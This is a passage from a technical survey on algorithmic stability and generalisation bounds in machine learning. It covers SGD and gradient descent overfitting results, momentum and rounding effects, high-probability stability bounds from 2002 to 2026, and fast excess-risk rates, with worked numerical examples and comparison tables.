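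Training is slow when step sizes fall as 1/t. Their sum is about 9.8 after 10,000 steps and only about 19 after 100 million. Ma and colleagues compared step sizes falling as 1/t and 1/√t on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and found that the network trained faster and reached higher accuracy with 1/√t. They also prove a bound for 1/√t, but only for a special class of networks.

Experiments by Hardt and colleagues suggest that their theory is too pessimistic. They trained pairs of neural networks with constant step sizes on versions of CIFAR-10 that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, as the convex formula predicts, although the networks were not convex.

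### Losses with corners

Many convex losses have corners, including the hinge loss of support vector machines and the survey loss on which ERM fails. At a corner, two runs can move apart even when they use the same example. If the loss is |h| and the runs are at 0.001 and −0.001, a step of size 0.1 sends them to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, bounded the damage. On a shared convex loss, the gradients pull the two runs towards each other, so only overshooting can separate them. A step adds at most (2ηL)² to the squared distance. After T steps, overshooting accounts for a distance of at most 2ηL√T, and together with the effect of the replaced example this gives

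γ ≤ 2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n.

For one pass with step size 1/√n, the first term is 2L² for every n. If L = B = 1, that term is 2. The losses of any two hypotheses on the same example already differ by at most 2, so the bound is vacuous.

Bassily and colleagues also found losses on which SGD is this unstable, so a sharper proof would not help. Their loss is flat around the starting point, so a run on the unmodified sample never moves. Replacing one example gives the other run a tiny push off the flat region. Each later step is perpendicular to the previous ones, so T steps of length η end up a distance of η√T from the start. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/η²) dimensions, or 10,000 for one pass over 10,000 examples.

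Smaller steps solve the problem, but more of them are needed. Low training error requires ηT to be at least of order √n, while stability requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that T must be at least of order n². For 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps, or 10,000 passes over the data. With a step size of 1/(4n^1.5), the bound on expected excess risk is 0.035.

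Full-batch gradient descent cannot avoid such long training in the worst case. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that full-batch gradient descent needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, while SGD needs only order 1/ε². If full-batch gradient descent takes as few steps as SGD, it can overfit by a constant amount. Adding a penalty to the empirical risk essentially does not change this result.

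### A second pass can undo the first

By the fresh-example argument, one pass of SGD with steps of size 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n even when the loss is not smooth, but its uniform stability parameter can stay constant as n grows. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) studied what happens when the same algorithm continues into a second pass.

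They proved that, from the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a maximum of order 1. With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is √2. The second pass can therefore raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. Reducing the step size limits the damage, but after two passes even the best constant step size guarantees only order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 with 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 after one pass. Getting back to 1/√n takes order n² steps, as in Bassily and colleagues' calculation.

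The proof builds on Feldman's function, which has hidden directions that incur no penalty on the sample but a large one on new examples. During the first pass, the hypothesis stays near 0, but its tiny movements encode which examples SGD has drawn. After the pass, this encoding determines a direction that no training example penalises, and a second term in the loss moves SGD towards it. This cannot work during the first pass, because the remaining examples are independent of the current hypothesis and would penalise about half of the directions that no earlier example had penalised.

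If SGD draws examples at random with replacement, as in Hardt and colleagues' proof, the same overfitting can occur after on the order of n log n steps, when SGD has probably drawn every example at least once. Reshuffling the data between passes does not prevent this overfitting.

The theorem is about the worst case, and its conditions are demanding:

- The loss has corners. For a smooth convex loss, the bound of Hardt and colleagues limits γ to 4L²/√n after two passes with steps of size 1/√n, so the second pass at most doubles the stability bound.
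- The number of dimensions grows in proportion to the sample. The construction uses 512n + 1 dimensions, or about 5 million for 10,000 examples. Some growth of this kind is necessary, because with far more examples than dimensions, uniform convergence would keep the generalisation gap small.
- The guaranteed damage is small in absolute terms. For 34 or more passes, the main calculation in the proof gives an excess risk of only about 0.00004, which exceeds 1/√n only when n is above half a billion. However, this figure does not shrink as n and d grow together, whereas the excess risk after one pass tends to zero.

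On other problems, repeated passes help. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies linear regression with noisy labels. The excess risk of one-pass SGD is at least proportional to the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature across directions, whatever the schedule of step sizes, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large. With many passes and a suitable schedule, the leading term of the excess risk no longer depends on the ratio, and SGD reaches the best possible rate. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether a second pass can do serious harm when the loss depends only on a linear score, a case in which uniform convergence holds.

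They also show that one pass of SGD can learn without nearly minimising empirical risk and without generalising, like the rule in Example 2 of the 2010 paper. For every large enough n, there is a problem on which one pass with steps of size 1/√n returns, with probability at least 1/2, a hypothesis whose empirical risk is a constant above the minimum. Its population risk is still close to the best possible. SGD moves the hypothesis in a direction that increases the loss on many early training examples but almost never on new ones, so the hypothesis does worse on the training data than on fresh data. Stability bounds cannot explain this success, because they work by showing that the generalisation gap is small.

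### Long runs of full-batch gradient descent

In full-batch gradient descent, very small steps can make the η√T term of the stability bound negligible, but the remaining term, ηT/n, still grows with the length of training. Until recently, the only proofs that this kind of long training causes overfitting required a number of steps exponential in n.

Burla and Livni reduced this requirement from exponential to polynomial with the construction they used for ERM. For every ηT above √n, they found a convex Lipschitz problem in 6n dimensions on which, with probability at least 1/2, gradient descent has an excess risk of order

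√(ηT/n^1.5),

up to a constant maximum. Because each step uses the whole sample, a single step is enough to record it, and the hypothesis then drifts towards the hidden direction.

At ηT = √n, the lower bound and the ηT/n upper bound are both of order 1/√n. For larger ηT, the upper bound grows faster. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, the lower bound is 0.03 and the upper bound is 0.1 at ηT = 1,000, and they are 0.1 and 1 at ηT = 10,000. Gradient descent can therefore start to overfit by a constant amount somewhere between ηT = n and ηT = n^1.5, but the exact point is unknown. The lower bound does not apply to smooth losses.

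The question requires a bounded hypothesis set. Without one, the coin-betting loss −Lzh produces a gap of order ηT/n even in one dimension, but only because h and its loss can grow without limit. Burla and Livni point out that the learning problem is then not well-posed, so the example does not show a weakness of gradient descent.

### Momentum and rounding

Most practical versions of SGD add momentum, so each step also includes a fading sum of past gradients. Each gradient's weight is multiplied by the momentum parameter μ at every step. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation, and a result by Amit Attia and Tomer Koren seemed to support this. They showed that for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a full-batch algorithm whose momentum parameter rises towards 1, uniform stability can deteriorate exponentially with the number of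 steps, even on smooth convex losses.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) gives a more favourable result for SGD with a fixed momentum parameter μ below 1. It measures stability by the root-mean-square distance between the hypotheses before and after replacing one example, averaged over samples. For smooth convex losses, momentum increases the bound on this distance by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2). This expression is about 32 at μ = 0.9, a common setting, and 1,000 at μ = 0.99.

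Despite these factors, the expected excess risk is still of order 1/√n if the step size is multiplied by 1 − μ and the algorithm runs for at least order n/(1 − μ) steps, or about ten passes over the data at μ = 0.9. This does not contradict Attia and Koren's result, because it concerns a randomised algorithm, a fixed momentum parameter and an average over samples instead of the worst one. It also requires small steps, below about 0.0025/β for classical momentum with μ = 0.9, whereas Hardt and colleagues allow up to 2/β without momentum.

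All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied gradient methods that round every update to the nearest multiple of a fixed unit. Suppose the unit is 0.01 and full-batch gradient descent computes an update of 0.0049 on S and 0.0051 on S′ at every step. The run on S never moves, while the run on S′ moves by 0.01 each time, so after 1,000 steps the distance between them is 10.

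Uniform stability can therefore worsen in proportion to T and not improve as n grows. The generalisation gap is smaller, because only a fraction of samples, of order 1/√n, lie close enough to a rounding boundary for one example to matter. Shin and Park proved that with two possible examples and a fixed step size, the worst-case gap is of order T/√n, compared with T/n in exact arithmetic. SGD is less sensitive to this rounding, since a replaced example can directly affect an update only when SGD draws it. Its uniform stability is of order T/n in one dimension and can reach T²/n in two or more, where rounding can also increase the distance between two runs on steps that use the same example.

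## High-probability bounds for stable algorithms, 2018 to 2026

The stability bounds for regularised ERM and SGD limit only the average gap over samples, but a developer has just one sample. With γ = 0.01, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 results for uniformly stable rules do not rule out a gap of 0.2 on half of all samples and −0.2 on the other half.

Markov's inequality turns a small mean into a guarantee for a single sample only if the quantity is never negative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could use it for ERM, which rarely has a large negative gap, but the resulting guarantee worsens in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. Feldman and Vondrák point out that this matters when a developer trains many times. If the developer tries 100 settings and keeps the version with the lowest training error, each version needs a failure probability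 of 0.0005 for the developer to be 95% sure that the guarantee holds for all 100. The factor 1/δ then rises from 20 to 2,000, while ln(1/δ) rises only from 3.0 to 7.6.

The 2002 bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ), but it includes a term of order γ√n. This term does not shrink as n grows if γ is of order 1/√n, as it is for well-tuned regularised ERM and SGD.

### Stability error and sampling error

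Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, split the gap into two parts. Let f̄(z) be the expected loss on z of a predictor that the rule learns from a fresh sample of n examples. Then the gap F(A(S)) − Fₛ(A(S)) is the sum of

- the stability error, E[f(A(S), z) − f̄(z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ [f(A(S), zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ)], and
- the sampling error, E[f̄(z)] − (1/n) Σᵢ f̄(zᵢ),

where the expectations are over a new example z, with S held fixed.

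The function f̄ does not depend on S, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it does to a predictor chosen in advance. The sampling error is therefore at most of order M√(ln(1/δ)/n). The stability error measures how much the predictor's dependence on S favours the training examples over new ones, so it is zero for a rule whose output does not depend on S.

Since 2018, successive papers have tightened the bound on the stability error. The table omits all constants and uses M = 1 and 95% confidence, so its values show how the bounds scale but are not usable guarantees.

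| Year | Order of the bound on the stability error | n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 | n = 100 million, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2018 | √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 2019 | γ ln(n) ln(n/δ) | 1.12 | 0.039 |
| 2020 | γ ln(n) ln(1/δ) | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.030 | 0.00030 |
| For comparison: sampling error | M√(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.017 | 0.00017 |

The 2019 bound is larger than the 2018 bound in both columns because of its two logarithms. With γ = 1/√n, it becomes smaller only above about ten billion examples. But it was the first bound with a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ and a stability error that shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, when γ does.

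### Why the 2002 bound is too large

Suppose one training example zᵢ is replaced with a fresh example and the algorithm is retrained. The contribution of zᵢ is the new predictor's population risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. By uniform stability, the average of the n contributions is within 2γ of the gap. Because the new predictor is trained without zᵢ, the contribution of zᵢ has mean zero whatever the other examples are.

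As the other examples vary, a single contribution can fluctuate by order γ√n, which is 1 for n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01. The contributions are only weakly correlated, but in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019; conference version 2020), Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy explain that the 2002 argument would give the same bound if all these fluctuations were copies of a single random variable.

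The covariance is the expected product of the contributions of zᵢ and zⱼ. We can subtract from the contribution of zᵢ the value it would have if a fresh example replaced zⱼ. This does not change the expected product, because the subtracted value does not depend on zⱼ and the contribution of zⱼ has mean zero over zⱼ. The same argument works with i and j exchanged. After both subtractions, the covariance is the expected product of two differences, each at most 2γ, so it is at most 4γ².

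For M = 1, the mean square of the average contribution is therefore at most 4γ² + 1/n. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0005, so the root mean square is at most about 0.022. Adding the difference of 2γ = 0.02 gives a root-mean-square gap of at most about 0.042.

Feldman and Vondrák were the first to use an argument of this kind, in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018). They proved that the mean squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap in this example is then at most 0.19 with 95% confidence. But this bound grows like 1/√δ, so for the developer with 100 versions it is 1.9, which is useless.

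### 2018: selecting the worst of many runs

To replace 1/√δ with a logarithm, Feldman and Vondrák considered m imaginary runs of the same rule on independent samples. If the gap in a single run exceeds some value with probability δ, then the gap will probably exceed that value in at least one of m runs when m is several times 1/δ. A bound on the expected largest gap among m runs therefore also bounds the value that a single run's gap exceeds with probability of order 1/m.

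They bounded the largest gap by treating the search for the worst run as part of the algorithm. They selected a run at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its gap. Always selecting the run with the largest gap would be unstable, because replacing one example could change which run that is. Random selection of this kind comes from differential privacy, a data protection standard that limits how much any one record can affect the probability of each output.

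Replacing one example then hardly changes the selection probabilities, so training m predictors and selecting one is a stable procedure, and its expected gap is small for the same reason that a single stable rule's is. A stronger preference for large gaps brings the selected run closer to the worst one but makes the selection less stable. If ε measures the strength of this preference and γ is at least 1/n, the shortfall from the worst run's gap is of order γ ln(m)/ε and the loss of stability is of order ε. These balance at √(γ ln m), and setting m to about 1/δ gives the 2018 bound. The extra runs exist only in the proof, so the learner does not have to change its algorithm.

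### 2019: smaller blocks and a narrower range

The 2019 paper by Feldman and Vondrák contains a simpler proof of a bound of the same order. The gap on the whole sample is an average of the gaps on smaller blocks of examples. For a block of k examples, the 2002 argument gives a bound of order γ√k + 1/√k. With γ = 0.01, this is 1.01 for k = 10,000 but 0.2 for k = 100, the best block size.

Small blocks have a larger sampling error, and the main idea of the 2019 proof is to reduce it by narrowing the range of the loss. As the k examples in a block vary, the loss on any given point usually stays within about γ√k of its mean. Feldman and Vondrák subtract this mean, which adds one sampling error, and cut off the rare values outside that range. They then divide the block into smaller blocks and repeat the procedure.

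With γ = 0.01, the window extends about 0.5 on either side of the mean for blocks of 2,500 examples and about 0.25 for blocks of 625. Each time the block shrinks to a quarter, the window halves, so the window divided by √k stays at 0.01. Each round therefore adds an error of order γ, up to logarithms. Reaching blocks of a single example from 10,000 examples takes about seven rounds. The number of rounds grows like ln n, which produces the factor ln(n) in the bound.

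Cutting off the loss is the difficult part of the proof because it can shift the average loss over the population, and subtracting that shift can double γ in every round. Feldman and Vondrák let the position of the window depend on the sample so that the average stays at zero and γ does not grow.

The result gave regularised ERM an excess risk of order ln(n/δ)/√n, which confirmed, up to a factor of ln n, what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had suspected in 2010. It also gave a nearly optimal guarantee for SGD on smooth convex losses that holds with high probability over both the sample and the algorithm's random choices.

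### 2020: averaging out the other examples

Bousquet and colleagues found a shorter proof of a stronger bound. They group the examples into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on until one group contains the whole sample. For 10,000 examples, this takes 14 levels.

The proof averages the contribution of zᵢ over its partner, then over the other pair in its group of four, then over the other half of its group of eight, and so on until the result depends only on zᵢ. The resulting terms are independent across examples, so their average is of the same order as the sampling error.

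The stability error comes from the steps along the way:

1. Averaging over k examples changes a contribution by order γ√k, by the bounded-differences inequality.
2. In a group of k examples, the k changes are independent and have mean zero if the examples outside the group are fixed. Their sum is therefore of order √k · γ√k = γk.
3. Each level has n/k such groups, so the changes at one level add up to at most order γn. Dividing by n gives γ.

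With log₂ n levels, the total is of order γ ln n. To include the confidence level, Bousquet and colleagues bound the p-th moments of these sums (the expected p-th powers of their absolute values). The p-th root of each moment grows in proportion to p, so choosing p close to ln(1/δ) gives the factor ln(1/δ).

Since the mean-square bound has no factor of ln n, they asked whether it could be removed at higher confidence levels too.

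### 2026: all pairs at once

Thanh Nguyen-Cung and Binh T. Nguyen answered this question in August 2026 in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. They first prove the bound for examples that are independent fair signs, then extend it to arbitrary distributions by comparing two independent copies of the sample. Their November paper, *Algorithmic Stability I*, has a different proof and covers more cases, including bounds on the gap between training and population gradients.

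The 2020 proof bounds each level separately and adds the bounds, which produces the logarithm. In the November proof, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen break each contribution into components instead of using levels, with one component for every group of examples on which the contribution jointly depends. They divide each component of zᵢ's contribution equally among the other examples in its group. This turns the stability error into a single sum over pairs (i, j), in which each term depends on how much zᵢ's contribution changes when a fresh example replaces zⱼ.

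The proof bounds this sum by combining all pairs into one operator, then bounding the operator's mean-square size and how often it takes large values. Interpolating between these two estimates gives a bound for every moment. The changes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. There are n(n − 1) pairs and each change is at most 2γ, so the square root is at most about 2γn. Dividing by n leaves a bound of order γ, without a logarithm of n.

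For rules that are more sensitive to some positions in the sample than to others, the new bound can replace γ with the root mean square of the n positions' stability parameters. A 2024 bound by Fan and Lei also did this, but had an extra factor of ln n. The earlier learner that sees 10,000 coin flips and bets on the majority of the first 100 has uniform stability 1, but its root mean square is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. For a randomised algorithm, the bound limits the root-mean-square gap over the algorithm's random choices, on all but a fraction δ of samples.

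The constants in these bounds are large. With γ = 1/√n, M = 1 and 95% confidence, the explicit 2018 bound on the whole gap falls below 1 only at about 420,000 examples, and the November 2026 bound at about 178,000. The 2002 bound never falls below 1, however many examples there are. With a million examples, the 2018 and 2026 bounds are 0.81 and 0.42, while the 2018 mean-square bound gives 0.019 by Chebyshev's inequality. With these constants, the 2026 bound is tighter than the Chebyshev bound only for failure probabilities below about 1 in 70,000.

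### Lower bounds

Could a better proof reduce the bound further? Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that the dependence on n and γ is already right, up to logarithms. For every n and every γ up to M, they constructed a γ-stable rule and a learning problem on which the gap is at least

γ/4 + M/(32√n)

with probability at least 3/64, or about 5%.

Their problem has many perpendicular directions, each with one point on either side of the origin. The rule receives a direction and must predict the point, and its loss is the distance between its prediction and the point. It predicts the origin unless the sample contains a point in that direction, in which case it moves its prediction towards that point by a small amount, of order γ. This lowers the loss on the training point and raises the loss on the opposite point equally, so the training loss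 falls by order γ while the population risk stays the same.

The M/√n term comes from chance imbalance in the sample. In half of the directions, points are twice as far from the origin and have about twice the loss. With probability at least 3/32, the sample contains at least √n/2 more near points than far ones, so its average loss is too low by order M/√n. Even among such samples, the training points all lie in different directions at least half the time, because there are 4n² directions.

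This lower bound holds with a fixed probability, so it does not show whether the gap must grow with ln(1/δ) as the required confidence increases. Bousquet and colleagues had constructed random variables with this growth, but their range increases with n, which is impossible for the contributions of a learner with bounded loss.

In August 2026, Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, settled the question with a learner whose loss is bounded, for failure probabilities down to e^(−cn), where c is a constant. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen covers all confidence levels. For every n, M and γ, it gives a single learning problem and a γ-stable rule for which, at every p ≥ 1, the gap is at least

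(1/256) · min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p). With p = ln(1/δ), this matches the upper bound up to a constant.

The construction for large n uses examples with a vast number of yes-or-no features, each present in half of the population. In a few percent of samples, one of these features appears by chance in more than three quarters of the training examples. The rule then reduces its loss on every example with that feature by γ/2 for each training example above the three-quarters mark, up to M/8. Replacing one training example changes each feature's count by at most one, so the rule remains stable.

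This reduction applies to more than three quarters of the training examples but only half of the population, so it creates a gap at least a quarter as large as the reduction. While the number of training examples above the threshold is moderate, each additional one lowers the probability of the event by a factor of at most about eight. The probability of a gap of order γr therefore falls only exponentially in r, so γ must be multiplied by ln(1/δ). A separate random sign in each example produces the sampling error.

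Both constructions use rules designed to overfit as much as their stability allows. Another rule with the same γ may have a much smaller gap, but proving this requires more information than γ and M.

### The sampling error remains

With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and 95% confidence, and leaving out constants, the stability and sampling terms add up to 0.047 for γ = 0.01. The total falls to 0.020 for γ = 0.001 and to 0.017 for γ = 0, where the rule ignores its data and only the sampling term remains. Greater stability therefore cannot reduce this bound on the gap below order M/√n. Up to constants and the factor ln(1/δ), a rule with γ = M/√n already has as good a guarantee as one that ignores its data.

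In the November 2026 bound, the main sampling term is proportional to the standard deviation of the returned predictor's loss, and there is a smaller term of order M ln(1/δ)/n. For a classifier with a true error of 1%, this standard deviation is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for one that is wrong half the time. The main sampling term is then five times smaller, but it still shrinks like 1/√n if the true error stays at 1%. If the true error and γ both fall like 1/n, the whole bound does too.

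## When excess risk falls faster than 1/√n, 2009 to 2026

Sampling error of order M/√n limits how closely training error can match true error, however stable the learning rule is. It does not have to limit excess risk, because excess risk compares two predictors whose losses can share much of the same noise.

Suppose a kitchen scale reads one gram too low, exactly right or one gram too high, each with probability 1/3. A learner sees the errors z of n test readings and chooses a correction h between −1 and 1, with loss

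(h − z)²/2 = z²/2 − hz + h²/2.

The best correction is 0, and ERM returns the average error z̄. The term z²/2 makes the training loss of h = 0 fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.24/√n, or 0.0024 for 10,000 readings. But it adds the same amount to the loss of every correction, so it cancels when the learner compares z̄ with 0. The excess risk is z̄²/2, which has expectation 1/(3n), or 0.00003 for the same 10,000 readings.

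How much noise cancels depends on the problem, and each of the conditions below limits what remains.

### Labels that some hypothesis fits perfectly

If some hypothesis makes no mistakes, the labels have no noise, and a single mistake on the training data rules out any other hypothesis. A filter with a true error above ε gets all n messages right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). With N filters, the probability that any such filter gets every message right is at most N·e^(−εn). ERM therefore has an error of at most ln(N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 filters, 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.001, while uniform convergence gives 0.046 without assuming that a perfect filter exists. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √(d/n).

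Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2010 that smooth losses allow a gradual version of this. Let F* be the lowest population risk in the class. For a non-negative smooth loss and a class such as linear predictors of bounded norm, they obtained an excess risk of order

1/n + √(F*/n),

up to logarithmic factors, as Zhang, Yang and Jin (2017), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization*, report. Smoothness matters because it makes gradients small wherever the loss is small. For a β-smooth loss, a step of length ‖∇f‖/β downhill lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below zero, so ‖∇f‖² is at most 2βf. Near a hypothesis with low loss, a small change in h therefore changes the loss on most examples very little.

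With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, the bound is 0.0051 for F* = 0.25, 0.0011 for F* = 0.01 and 0.0002 for F* = 0.0001. If F* is fixed and above zero, the fast rate is temporary. For F* = 0.01, the √(F*/n) term becomes larger than the 1/n term after 100 examples, and from then on the bound shrinks like 1/√n.

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of order d/n + √(F*/n) for ERM on general smooth convex losses, where d here is the number of dimensions. Feldman's smooth construction shows that the factor d is unavoidable for ERM.

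### Strong convexity, and the price of adding it

The scale has a minimum risk of 1/3, so low noise cannot explain its fast rate. Its loss is strongly convex, with λ = 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that if every loss is λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, ERM has an expected excess risk of at most 4L²/(λn). This follows from stability, because ERM then has γ ≤ 4L²/(λn) and its expected excess risk is at most γ. For the scale, L = 2 and the bound is 16/n, about 50 times the true value.

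Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² makes any convex loss strongly convex, but the resulting 1/n guarantee applies to the penalised risk, whose minimiser may be a poor hypothesis for the original loss.

The coin-betting loss −zh, with h between −1 and 1, makes the cost explicit. Suppose z = ±1 has mean μ = 1/√n, so the coin is only just biased. The best bet is h = 1. For λ ≥ μ, the penalised population risk has its minimum at h = μ/λ, where the original excess risk is μ(1 − μ/λ). With 10,000 flips, μ is 0.01:

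| λ | Minimiser of the penalised risk | Its excess risk | Stability bound, 4L²/(λn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.0400 |

If λ is at least 2μ, the penalty adds at least μ/2, which is 1/(2√n). If λ is smaller, the stability bound is above 2/√n. Every choice of λ therefore leaves at least one of the two at order 1/√n or larger, so the guarantee returns to order 1/√n, as it did for regularised ERM. A fixed λ gives a 1/n rate only when the designer wants to minimise the penalised risk itself.

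### The Bernstein condition

Perfect labels and strong convexity have a common feature: a hypothesis that is nearly as good as h* has nearly the same loss as h* on most examples. The Bernstein condition states this directly. For some constant K and some exponent θ between 0 and 1, every hypothesis h must satisfy

E[(f(h, z) − f(h*, z))²] ≤ K·(F(h) − F(h*))^θ.

A rough calculation gives the rate. Let e be the excess risk of h. On a sample of n examples, the difference between the training losses of h and h* fluctuates by at most about √(K·e^θ/n). ERM is likely to prefer h only if this fluctuation is at least as large as e. Solving for e gives an excess risk of order

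(K/n)^(1/(2−θ)),

apart from the effect of the size of the class. With K = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 for θ = 0, 0.002 for θ = 1/2 and 0.0001 for θ = 1. The case θ = 0 always holds, with K = M², and gives the usual 1/√n.

With perfect labels and the 0–1 loss, h* has zero loss, so the left-hand side is F(h) and the condition holds with θ = K = 1. Under strong convexity, let r be the distance from h to h*. The left-hand side is at most L²r² and the excess risk is at least (λ/2)r², so the condition holds with θ = 1 and K = 2L²/λ, as Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy point out in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021).

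Classification with noisy labels can also satisfy the condition. If a classifier h disagrees with the best possible classifier h* on a message that is spam with probability p, its probability of error on that message is |2p − 1| higher. The mail service's three kinds of message have spam rates of 10%, 40% and 80%, so each disagreement raises the probability of error by at least 0.2. The share of messages on which a filter disagrees with the best one is therefore at most five times its excess risk, which gives θ = 1 and K = 5. The one-link filter reaches this limit, since it disagrees with the best filter on 30% of messages and has an excess risk of 0.06.

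The Tsybakov noise condition allows some inputs to be nearly ambiguous. It requires that, for small t, the share of inputs with |2p − 1| ≤ t is at most of order tˢ. A larger s means fewer nearly ambiguous inputs. The condition implies θ = s/(s + 1), so the rate is n^(−2/3) at s = 1 and approaches 1/n as s grows.

### Why the two coins stay slow

In the two-coin problem, exactly one of the two bets wins on every flip. Their losses always differ by 1, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels none of the noise. The left-hand side of the Bernstein condition is 1 and the excess risk of the wrong bet is 2ε, so for θ = 1, K must be at least 1/(2ε).

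For any one biased coin, K is finite, and the excess risk falls quickly once n is large. But the worst-case coin has ε of order 1/√n, so K is of order √n and K/n is of order 1/√n. A fast rate for a whole family of distributions needs a single K that works for all of them, and no such K exists when the family includes coins arbitrarily close to fair.

The coins violate the other conditions too. The best bet still loses almost half the time, so the minimum risk is not small. The loss −zh is linear in h, so it has no curvature.

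### Joining stability to the Bernstein condition

The 2009 result for strongly convex losses bounds only the mean excess risk. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of order L²/(λnδ) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked whether ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ. The high-probability bounds on the generalization gap did not help, because their M/√n term would carry over to the excess risk. Uniform convergence did not help either, because it fails in these problems even close to the best hypothesis.

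Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy solved the problem, up to a factor of ln n, by combining the two sampling errors before bounding them. As before, let f̄(z) be the expected loss on z of a predictor learned from a fresh sample. The proof has four steps:

1. The generalisation gap is a stability error, of order γ ln(n) ln(1/δ), plus the sampling error of f̄.
2. Excess risk also contains the sampling error of h*, with the opposite sign. Together, the two form the sampling error of the difference f̄(z) − f(h*, z).
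3. By the Bernstein condition with θ = 1, the variance of this difference is at most K times the expected excess risk e. Its sampling error is therefore of order √(Ke/n), plus a term of order M/n.
4. The bound on e now contains e itself. But √(Ke/n) is at most e/2 + K/(2n), so half of e moves to the left-hand side and only terms of order 1/n remain.

For a γ-stable ERM, the excess risk is then, with probability 1 − δ, of order

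(γ ln n + (M + K)/n) · ln(1/δ).

With strongly convex losses, this becomes L² ln(n) ln(1/δ)/(λn). Another result in the same paper, which does not need the Bernstein condition, bounds the true error of any γ-stable rule by twice its training error plus a term of order (γ ln n + M/n) ln(1/δ). This gives a fast rate for stable rules that fit the data almost perfectly. Stability and a close fit often conflict, however. Weakening the penalty in least-squares regression, for example, reduces the training error but makes the method less stable.

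In 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen settled the question from 2009 by removing the factor ln n, using their bound on sums over pairs of examples. For strongly convex losses, they applied this bound to the lowest empirical risk rather than to the predictor that attains it. The resulting guarantee covers every empirical minimiser at once and extends to problems with several minimisers if the empirical risk grows at least quadratically with distance from the set of minimisers.

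With L = λ = 1, 10,000 examples and all constants omitted, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | 0.0028 | 0.0070 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |

The explicit 2026 bound for exact ERM, 1310·L²(2 + ln(1/δ))/(λn), has such a large constant that applying Markov's inequality to the 2009 bound of 4L²/(λn) gives a tighter result at ordinary confidence levels. The 2026 bound is tighter only when δ is below about 1 in 3,300.

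Stopping an algorithm short of the minimum can increase its excess risk by more than the optimisation error Δ. With λ-strong convexity, the output can be √(2Δ/λ) away from the minimiser, which can change an L-Lipschitz loss by L√(2Δ/λ). To keep this change at order 1/n, Δ must be of order 1/n². Full-batch gradient descent on losses with corners reaches that accuracy after order n² steps, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy show that order ln n steps are enough if the losses are smooth as well as strongly convex.

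### What a rate of 1/n² requires

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues proved the first bound of order 1/n² for ERM. It requires smooth, non-negative convex losses, a strongly convex population risk, a minimum risk F* of order 1/n, and a sample larger than order dβ/λ. In *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* (2024), Zhu, Li and Liu used stability to replace the sample-size condition with n ≥ 16(β/λ)² ln(6/δ), which does not depend on the dimension d. For β/λ = 100 and 95% confidence, this is about 766,000 examples.

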